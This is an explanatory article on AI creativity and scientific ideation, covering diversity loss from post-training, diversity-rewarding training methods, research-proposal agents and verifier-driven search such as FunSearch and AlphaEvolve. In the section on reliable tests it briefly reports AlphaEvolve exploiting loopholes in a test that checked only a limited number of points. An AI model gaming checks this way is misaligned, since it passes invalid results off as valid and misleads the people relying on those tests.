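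When developers train a model to earn a higher reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The reward minus the penalty is highest when each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a model is asked how to use a brick and proposes a doorstop 60 percent of the time, a paperweight 30 percent and a drum 10 percent, with rewards of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. With β at 0.1, the drum falls to about 4 percent. With β at 0.02, it falls below 0.1 percent, although its reward is only 0.1 lower than the others'.

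The rewards also tend to favor familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer answers a model already finds likely, even when alternatives are equally correct, so even a reward that measured people's preferences perfectly would keep this bias. The loss of diversity isn't inevitable, though. On some datasets, models give more varied answers than the people they imitate.

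Training examples also matter. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks three versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers published every intermediate stage. Think was trained to copy about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. Instruct continued from that stage of Think with a broader mix of examples. RL-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning, without copying examples first. The table shows the percentage change from the original model in embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, averaged over 15 tasks.

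| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying example answers | −62 | −38 | – |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | −4 | −23 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity left | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning, so optimizing for reward can't fully explain it. But in Think and Instruct, that last stage rewarded only answers that could be checked, as in math, and such rewards may narrow a model's outputs less than rewards based on taste.

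Quality and diversity conflicted most in creative writing. An LLM judge preferred stories from Think and Instruct to the original model's more than 97 percent of the time, but their diversity fell by about 63 percent. Think's stories became more alike even though their vocabulary became more varied. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

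### Whether different models converge

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models give similar answers, in addition to each model repeating itself. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and had each of 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and most models compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes, but they didn't test either, so the similarity between models isn't necessarily a result of post-training.

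These similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range across models. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8, but Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this baseline.

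Schaeffer and colleagues accept that one idea dominates. The river appeared in 90.2 percent of the answers they re-examined from the original study. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 leading models with human writers and found that the models gave significantly less varied answers. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family.

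### Multiplying quality by diversity

One way to counter the narrowing is to give a lower reward to answers that resemble the others. Most methods that do this build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method described in the first section, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average. The scores usually come from a reward model, a program trained to predict people's preferences.

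*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, a method that sets each answer's reward to its quality multiplied by its diversity. A classifier identifies answers that say essentially the same thing, and an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it.

In their example, a model writes four short jokes about programming. Two play on the double meaning of "bug", so each differs from two of the three other jokes and has a diversity of 2/3. The remaining two each differ from all three other jokes and have a diversity of 1. The quality scores below are made up to show the arithmetic, and the push is a joke's score minus the group's average.

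| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Push from quality alone | Push from quality × diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug joke 1 | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.23 | +0.07 |
| Bug joke 2 | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.53 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| Joke 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.03 | +0.17 |
| Joke 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.38 | −0.23 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces the first bug joke most strongly. DARLING's reward reinforces the third most, while still discouraging the fourth because it is bad. DARLING multiplies the quality and diversity scores, so nonsense with a quality of 0 and a diversity of 1 gets no reward, whereas adding the scores would give it a reward of 1.

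In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, DARLING improved both quality and diversity. They measured quality by the percentage of comparisons a model won on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, and diversity by the number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Measure | Before | Ordinary GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Quality | 31.9 | 48.7 | 55.2 |
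| | Distinct answers | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Quality | 44.6 | 73.3 | 80.4 |
| | Distinct answers | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |

DARLING also outperformed ordinary GRPO on both measures across a range of temperatures, so it moved the frontier for quality and diversity outward. Li, Zhang and colleagues think that rewarding diversity makes a model explore more during training and find better answers. But their evidence concerns diversity, not novelty. For example, when asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the larger Llama model answered "Amazon" every time before DARLING training. Afterward, it gave more varied but hardly new answers: Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

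Diversified GRPO, which Albalak and colleagues built as a baseline for Creative Priming, replaces the classifier with an answer's average embedding distance from the rest of its group. It multiplies this distance by the reward model's score, after passing the score through a curve that levels off at 1. With their settings, a raw score of −5 becomes 0.50, −3 becomes 0.88 and −1 becomes 0.98. An answer that scores −3 and is on average 0.3 away from the others gets a reward of 0.88 × 0.3 = 0.26. Once the quality score is high enough, raising it further barely increases the reward, but the reward still grows in proportion to distance.

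*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) trains on pairs of answers instead of groups. It trained two small models on about 42,000 pairs of human answers to creativity tests, in which raters had found one answer more creative. Each pair counts for more if the preferred answer scores high on a weighted sum of diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. Adding the quality signal raised quality but lowered whichever other property the training targeted. In 320 blind comparisons on a sentence-completion task, people preferred the version trained without the quality signal to every baseline, while the version with all four signals did slightly worse. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) trains on stories that combine passages from a model before and after post-training, and reports more diversity with minimal loss of quality.

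### Creative Priming

Albalak and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for its own novel answers is self-defeating, because the reward makes those answers more likely to recur, and an answer that keeps recurring is no longer novel. They call this the creative paradox. To avoid it, they leave the model that writes the answers unchanged and train a second model, the primer model, to write a short text of advice for each prompt.

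One prompt was to describe the first thing a time traveler notices in a new era. The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, described a shimmering sky with floating platforms. When given a primer with the advice to focus on one object that shouldn't exist in that era, it described an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks. The training rewards the primer, not the description written from it.

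For each prompt, the primer model writes eight primers, and the frozen model writes eight answers with each. A primer's reward is the product of six numbers between 0 and 1:

reward = C × D1 × D2 × J × D3 × D4

- C is the average, over the eight answers, of novelty times quality. Novelty is an answer's average embedding distance from eight answers that the original model wrote without a primer.
- D1 is how much the eight answers differ from one another, and D2 is how much they differ from the answers that the other primers produced.
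- J is an LLM judge's score for the primer itself, for instance on whether it offers a way of thinking that fits the prompt.
- D3 is how much the primer differs from the other primers for the same prompt, and D4 is how much it differs from primers for other prompts.

If C is 0.225, D1 is 0.3, D2 is 0.35, J is 0.8, D3 is 0.4 and D4 is 0.7, the reward is about 0.005. The small size doesn't matter, because training compares each primer only with the seven others for the same prompt. An otherwise identical primer that produced answers half as varied would get half the reward.

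Albalak and colleagues tested the methods on NoveltyBench's 100 prompts, with 64 answers to each. An LLM judge scored quality from 0 to 100. An answer's novelty here was its distance from the nearest of 64 answers by the untrained model, multiplied by 100. The last column gives the number of distinct answers left after removing those with a novelty below 20 or a quality below the untrained model's average for that prompt. All the trained methods in the table had novelty in their reward.

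| Method | Quality | Novelty | Diversity | Novel, good and distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 90.5 | 0 | 12.3 | 0 |
| Untrained model with an untrained primer | 91.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Diversified GRPO | 77.3 | 25.6 | 34.0 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Creative Priming | 85.7 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 22.8 |

Creative Priming's lead in the last column doesn't depend on the specific cutoffs used, since it also came first when Albalak and colleagues averaged over all possible cutoffs.

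They also tested whether Diversified GRPO would improve with more answers per prompt in training, raising the number from 8 to 64. Novelty rose from 25.6 to 33.5, but diversity fell from 34.0 to 28.6. The count of novel, good and distinct answers peaked at 15.3 with 32 answers per prompt and dropped to 9.7 with 64, when quality was 69.1. Giving quality more weight in the reward didn't help either, perhaps because most answers were already near the point where the quality reward levels off.

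### Whether priming escapes the trade-off

Creative Priming lost quality as it gained novelty on the model it was trained with, as the pressure claim predicts. The untrained primer scored 91.7 for quality and 13.1 for novelty. Training it without a novelty reward gave 88.2 and 21.2, and training it with one gave 85.7 and 25.0.

Creative Priming compares less favorably with DARLING, which was nearly as novel (24.7 against 25.0) and scored 2.7 points higher on quality when novelty was in its reward. Albalak and colleagues also tested DARLING after 6 of its 10 passes through the training data. It had a quality of 93.1 and a novelty of 19.1, beating the untrained model on both. This is hard to reconcile with the paradox, because DARLING rewards the answers directly. Creative Priming's main advantage is diversity (33.4 against 18.0 for the fully trained DARLING), which explains much of its lead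 in the number of distinct answers. Albalak and colleagues speak of "a concrete escape" in their summary, but elsewhere they write that priming "softens" the trade-off, which fits their numbers better.

The measure of novelty also favors their conclusion. It is the distance from the untrained model's answers, which stay fixed during training, so a system could repeat one new answer constantly and still score high. Something like this seems to have happened to Diversified GRPO with larger groups, as its answers moved away from the original ones while becoming more alike. The diversity terms in Creative Priming's reward discourage this, but the primer model also learns from its own successes, and most of the example primers in the paper begin with "Focus on". Albalak and colleagues suggest measuring novelty against everything a system has produced so far, which would be a fairer test of their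 argument.

An LLM judge scored quality, with the weaknesses described earlier. Surprise was one of its standard criteria, so an answer's unexpectedness could raise both its quality and novelty scores, which would make the trade-off look milder than it is. The judge also gave 91 out of 100 to a dad joke about using a brush to paint a wall and painting one's own face instead. Differences in length further complicate the comparison because the judge also scored completeness and conciseness. Diversified GRPO's answers averaged 23 tokens, against 141 for Creative Priming and 410 for DARLING.

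The best evidence that the trade-off can be avoided comes from models that the primer never trained with. Albalak and colleagues gave the primer's advice to two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-nano). Quality rose for all four. Sonnet's quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3, while its number of distinct answers went from 2.8 to 28.5. Novelty and quality improved together, at least by this judge's scores. The comparison doesn't include an untrained primer, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the training and how much from giving the models any specific advice at all.

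The prompts also made novelty easy. When asked to name a UFC fighter, the primed model chose Royce Gracie, while the untrained model chose Conor McGregor. Gracie is a new answer for the model but not for anyone who follows the sport, and it is no less useful because any real fighter is a correct answer. Unlike this answer, a research idea can fail by being too expensive or by not working.

### Rewards for research proposals

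*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of training to an agent that writes research proposals. Given the title of a US National Science Foundation grant, the agent takes up to five steps, such as searching for papers, simulating a debate or overturning an assumption, and then returns a proposal. For most steps, it also chooses how unconventional to be. For example, it can search for the obvious background or for work in a distant field.

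An LLM judge scores the finished proposal for novelty compared with retrieved papers, for feasibility and for relevance. Novelty and relevance are averaged over the proposal's separate ideas, but feasibility is the score of its least feasible plan, since one impossible phase can make the whole project fail. The reward is the average of the three scores, so it doesn't penalize uneven scores as a product would. A proposal that scores 0.9 for novelty, 0.3 for feasibility and 0.9 for relevance gets a reward of 0.7, the same as one that scores 0.7 on all three. If the scores were multiplied, the first proposal would get 0.24 and the second 0.34.

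Compared with the untrained model, the agent covered 27.8 percent more research directions and scored up to 66.2 points higher on originality and 32.0 points higher on predicted impact. These headline gains don't include feasibility, the score most likely to suffer. An overall score can hide such a loss. After reinforcement learning, the LDC idea generator from the previous section scored 5.7 overall against 5.3 for a rival, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* points out that these totals don't show the generator's trade-off between novelty and feasibility.

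*TIGER* (2026) mainly rewards ideas for matching one researcher's taste. A second model first rewrites each idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording can't raise the score. A judge then applies separate penalties for repackaging existing work, being hard to carry out and being incoherent. In both systems, a judge rates feasibility without anyone having tried the plan.

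## Systems that consult the literature or test their own ideas

The training methods in the previous section rely on a judge's guess about whether a plan would work. Other systems improve an idea after the first draft. Some look up related papers and revise the idea, while others run a program that tests each candidate and throws out the failures. Testing has produced the clearest examples of ideas that are both novel and useful, but few fields have a test that is fast and reliable enough for this.

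### Revising with the help of papers

The Creative AI Researcher is the system that Yu and colleagues built for their comparison of five methods. For each topic, it searches for papers and keeps up to 20 whose full text it can obtain. An LLM extracts the papers' problems, methods, results and limitations, along with the relations between them, such as one method outperforming another. The result is a graph in which each point is a concept and each line is a relation. A model then develops a proposal over several rounds by asking questions about the graph and adding to it with four operations. The operations can be illustrated with an invented example, the five-language test of an LLM's confidence:

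- Bisociation joins two unconnected concepts by putting a new one between them. The model could join "repeated sampling" and "machine translation" through "agreement across languages".
- Analogy copies a relation from one pair of concepts to a different pair. Independent witnesses strengthen a testimony, so answers in unrelated languages might strengthen an estimate of confidence.
- Exploration adds one new concept next to an existing one. From "agreement across languages", the model could move to "giving more weight to languages with more training text".
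- Elaboration makes a proposed concept more specific. "Agreement" could become "the share of five answers that match after translation into English", with a link to a published set of test questions.

A program checks the form of every operation. For example, it rejects an analogy that changes just one of the two concepts, because that only adds another item to a known relation. It rejected 218 of 1,656 attempts, usually because the model had left out a description or another required detail. The checks can't assess whether an idea is scientifically sound.

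Yu and colleagues ran all five methods on 40 topics from LiveIdeaBench, using GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2. LLM judges scored the ideas out of 10 as described earlier, rating originality from memory and novelty by comparison with related papers.

| Method | GPT-5.4: originality | GPT-5.4: feasibility | GPT-5.4: novelty | GLM-5.2: originality | GLM-5.2: feasibility | GLM-5.2: novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
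| Single prompt | 6.38 | 4.38 | 5.36 | 5.60 | 3.76 | 4.87 |
| Research Ideation Agent | 7.16 | 4.37 | 6.88 | 6.45 | 3.40 | 6.58 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.69 | 7.90 | 5.81 | 5.66 | 6.29 | 6.16 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 6.13 | 6.02 | 6.23 | 6.29 | 5.39 | 6.44 |
| Creative AI Researcher | 6.75 | 4.97 | 6.63 | 6.89 | 4.59 | 6.74 |

With GLM-5.2, as with GPT-5.4, the new system beat the single prompt on every measure, but no method led on both originality and feasibility. The new system also beat the Research Ideation Agent, the system from the 2024 expert study, on every measure with GLM-5.2. With each model, it scored about 0.6 points higher than The AI Scientist-v2 on originality and about a point lower on feasibility.

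The four operations probably contributed little to these gains. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that had the same papers and graph but wrote its proposal in one step, without mention of the operations. It scored 6.54 for originality and 5.10 for feasibility with GPT-5.4, and 6.81 and 4.77 with GLM-5.2. This version also beat the single prompt on both scores, and its proposals were rated slightly more feasible than the full system's. The full system's lead in originality was statistically significant with GPT-5.4 (0.21 points) but not with GLM-5.2 (0.08). A version that could revise over several rounds without the operations did about as well as the full system.

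Access to the papers is the more likely cause of the improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The single prompt asked for a short idea, while the other methods produced longer proposals that a model condensed before judging. Writing a whole proposal may help on its own.

### When the ideas ran

Yu and colleagues also tested effectiveness on machine learning tasks with automatic scores. They used the same program, taken from The AI Scientist-v2, to carry out both the new system's ideas and those of The AI Scientist-v2. They then counted how often each system beat each competitor on each task.

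| Tasks | Program's own ideas | Creative AI Researcher's ideas | Best other AI system | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight general tasks | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | – |
| Nine biomedical tasks | 53.7% | 64.8% | 40.7% | 72.2% |

The average scores were much closer. On the general tasks, the average improvement was 0.167 with the new system's ideas and 0.160 with the program's own. The biomedical comparison used one run per task, so luck could explain some of the difference.

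The judges had rated the new system's ideas as less feasible than those of The AI Scientist-v2, but its ideas did at least as well in practice. This doesn't prove the judges wrong, because they and the program worked on different ideas. A good score also doesn't always come from the idea. On one task, the new system proposed a change to how a model trains, but Yu and colleagues found no trace of it in the 100 saved versions of the code. The program's performance on validation data still rose from 0.876 to 0.914.

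### Choosing an assumption to break

*More Than Can Be Said* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) introduces InciteResearch, a system that starts from a researcher's vague remark instead of a topic. In one test, the remark was that luggage fitted only after someone had rearranged it, and the task was to turn this into a proposal about the causes of extreme weather. The system asks questions to find out what bothers the researcher, then lists hidden assumptions behind a line of research. It scores each assumption for how feasible it would be to work around and how novel the result would be, multiplies the two scores, and works around the assumption with the highest product. Like the products in the previous section, this product favors balanced scores over uneven ones.

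Even with this rule, the finished proposals were more novel and less feasible than those from a plain prompt to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a scale of 1 to 5, they scored 4.25 for novelty and 3.09 for feasibility, while the plain-prompt proposals scored 3.67 and 3.44. The rule balances novelty and feasibility only among the assumptions on the list, and the later steps can still produce a plan that is hard to carry out.

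The two LLM judges may have overstated the gain in novelty, because their instructions defined novelty partly in terms of "broken assumptions", which this system's proposals state explicitly. Two professors rated 26 proposals from one field without knowing their source, and agreed moderately with the judges (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement).

When Yu and Qiu removed the step that breaks an assumption, novelty fell to 3.50 and feasibility to 2.72, both below the plain prompt's scores. Removing the step may have damaged later steps that depend on it, so the drop does not necessarily show that the step improves novelty and feasibility.

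### Proposing many candidates and testing each

Some problems have solutions that are very hard to find but that a computer can check quickly. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses this property. One of the problems it was applied to is finding the largest cap set. A cap set is a set of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that contains no lines. Three different strings form a line if, in every position, their digits add up to a multiple of 3. With two digits, {00, 01, 10, 11} is a cap set, while {00, 01, 02} is a line.

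For n = 8, there are around 3^1,600 possibilities to search, far too many to try. FunSearch therefore looks for a short function that gives each string a priority. A fixed program takes the strings in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The search runs in a loop:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier functions from a database, favoring those with high scores, and shows them to an LLM.
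2. The LLM writes a new function to follow them.
3. An evaluator runs the new function and counts the strings in the resulting cap set.
4. FunSearch discards functions that crash, run too long or give an invalid result, and adds the others to the database with their scores.

To keep the functions varied, FunSearch divides the database into separate groups. Every four hours it deletes the half of the groups whose best functions are weakest and restarts each with the best function from a surviving group.

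The search used about a million LLM outputs and found a cap set of 512 strings for n = 8, larger than any known before. Any two strings determine the third string on their line, so a program can check this result by looking at only 130,816 pairs.

A record on a well-known open problem is new to the literature, so a model couldn't have copied it from its training data. It is also useful by the problem's own standard. A single score measures both novelty and usefulness, and raising it doesn't require trading one for the other. FunSearch also found a new and useful solution to a more practical problem, packing items into as few bins as possible as they arrive. The usual rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's rule does this only if the item would almost fill the bin, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fit. In a test with 100,000 items, it used 0.03 percent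 more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 percent for the usual rule.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extends the loop to whole files of code. It uses stronger models, so it needs thousands of outputs instead of millions, and it can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single test. It runs easy tests first and gives harder ones only to candidates that pass. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent.

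### Why a cheap and reliable test favors bold ideas

A system that can test its own ideas can tolerate more failures. Only four of 140 FunSearch runs found the cap set of size 512. If each run has a 4 in 140 chance of success, ten runs have a 25 percent chance of at least one success, and 100 runs have a 94 percent chance. The 136 failed runs used computing time, but nobody had to study their output.

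A test's reliability matters as much as its price. Suppose one in 1,000 of a bold generator's ideas works, compared with one in five of a cautious generator's. Suppose the test passes every working idea but sometimes passes a bad one. The table gives the share of passed ideas that work.

| Bad ideas that pass by mistake | Bold generator | Cautious generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 96% |
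| 1 in 20 | 2% | 83% |

If the test is perfect, the bold generator's bad ideas do no harm because none of them pass. If it passes one bad idea in 20, nearly all the bold generator's ideas that pass are worthless, while most of the cautious generator's are still good. An unreliable test therefore gives its users a reason to prefer safe ideas, even if nothing in the model links novelty to low usefulness.

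The cost of testing has a similar effect. At one cent per test, a working idea from the bold generator costs about $10. The researchers who carried out the 43 projects described earlier earned about $2,600 each. If each test cost that much, a working idea would cost about $2.6 million.

When a system can test its own ideas, variety can matter more than average quality. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They found that using only the most capable model sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheaper one. They suggest that the cheaper model's ideas were generally worse but added variety.

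A search that tries thousands of candidates tends to find weaknesses in the test, so the test needs careful design. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes, for instance when a test checked only a limited number of points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. A curve that must never fall below zero can pass such a test by dipping below zero between the points.

Building a good test can also be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, although Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem.

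A result can pass a test even if the method behind it isn't novel. According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas when nobody has had the time to look for it. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### The unit distance problem

In 2026, AI models settled two famous open questions in mathematics. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbors at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, a step of 3/5 across and 4/5 up also has length 1, so each point has 12 such neighbors, giving about 6n pairs. A spacing of 1/65 gives 36 neighbors and about 18n pairs. Finer grids improve on this only very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no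 arrangement could do fundamentally better.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The grids don't achieve this, because their number of pairs divided by n grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

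In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the argument. The grid steps of length 1 correspond to fractions such as (3 + 4i)/5, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with larger number systems that contain many more elements of length 1. Mathematicians had already counted such elements within one fixed system and built the infinite sequences of systems that the proof needs. One new part of the proof was to let the number system itself keep growing, so that the number of unit steps grows exponentially with its size.

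The disproof is therefore novel compared with the literature, even though most of its components are old. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise distinguishes the tools, which weren't new, from their use on this problem, which apparently was. In Chen and colleagues' study, models also preferred to connect existing bodies of work, and reviewers often dismiss such proposals as generic. This disproof, however, connected two distant fields and contradicted what most experts probably believed, and a proof could settle the matter.

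OpenAI tried a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. Unlike FunSearch, the model had no program scoring its attempts, and mathematicians checked the proof it produced. We can't tell from this success how often the model's other attempts failed, but a failed proof does little harm if experts can recognize it.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later attempt with a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. A system of many agents worked for 15 rounds and kept a record of partial results, objections and failures. It arrived at the same central approach, which suggests that more than one model could find the idea. But the researchers who chose the problem already knew that a disproof existed.

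### The Jacobian conjecture

The other result is even easier to verify. A polynomial map sends each point to a new point using formulas that contain only addition and multiplication. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) has the inverse (x, y) → (x − y², y), which is also a polynomial map. The Jacobian determinant describes how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it equals 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

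By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Verifying a counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, since such a map can't have an inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this check is extremely quick, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example. When there are too many possibilities to try at random, a quick test is not enough without a good way to generate candidates.

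### Fields without a cheap test

Most research has no comparable tests. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack cheap, clear, low-noise tests. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope. In their survey, Kong and colleagues found AI strongest on structured tasks with results that people or programs can check, and much weaker on tasks that require novelty or scientific judgment.

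*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which several agents generate hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. Scientists then tested some of its biological hypotheses. The system suggested drugs already in use or development for other conditions as candidates for treating acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. It also proposed an explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria, which matched a result that a research group had found but not yet published. The match is good evidence that the system can propose a correct hypothesis, although the group had already thought of this one.

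Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also used laboratory results to revise its ideas. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robin* how the system searched the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss, and proposed helping cells in the retina clear away debris. People carried out the experiments, and Robin analyzed the data and suggested further drugs to test. One of them, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, increased the clearing of debris in cultured cells. Using an existing drug is relatively feasible because doctors know much about its safety. The idea is novel because it matches the drug with a different disease, but only clinical trials can establish whether it helps patients.

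Such projects can test perhaps ten ideas. If one bold idea in 1,000 works, ten tests have about a 1 percent chance of finding one that does, compared with 89 percent for cautious ideas if one in five works. A laboratory with a small budget therefore has good reason to prefer cautious ideas, however many bold ones a model can write.

### Selection without a test

When a system can't test its ideas, someone has to choose which ones to pursue, and models don't yet do this well. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better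 human work, so letting a model choose among its own proposals may not help much. The tasks came from a single organization, and some of the same models do very well on problems with a clear score.

Human experts can partly take the place of a test. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the AI ideas that the first author picked by hand scored higher on every scale than those the agent ranked highest. If merit is normally distributed, the best of 20 ideas is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and a perfect test would find it. Choosing the idea that experts rate highest gains only about 1.9ρ standard deviations on average, where ρ is the correlation between their ratings and merit.

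Yu and colleagues estimated the reliability of that study's feasibility ratings at 0.219, which implies a ρ of about 0.47 (the square root of 0.219). Picking the highest-rated of 20 ideas would then gain about 0.9 standard deviations of feasibility, roughly half the gain from a perfect test. Even this may be optimistic, because the estimate is very uncertain and measures only agreement among the reviewers, who could all be wrong about the same idea.

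Experts can also help before a system generates any ideas. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did much better when a specialist in the problem wrote its instructions. In one case, they asked it for a small set of points of a certain kind, and it found only fairly large ones. When they ran it again and told it only that a much smaller set was possible, it soon found better ones and eventually matched the size they had mentioned. But the hint came from an already published result, and for a new research idea nobody would know what was possible.
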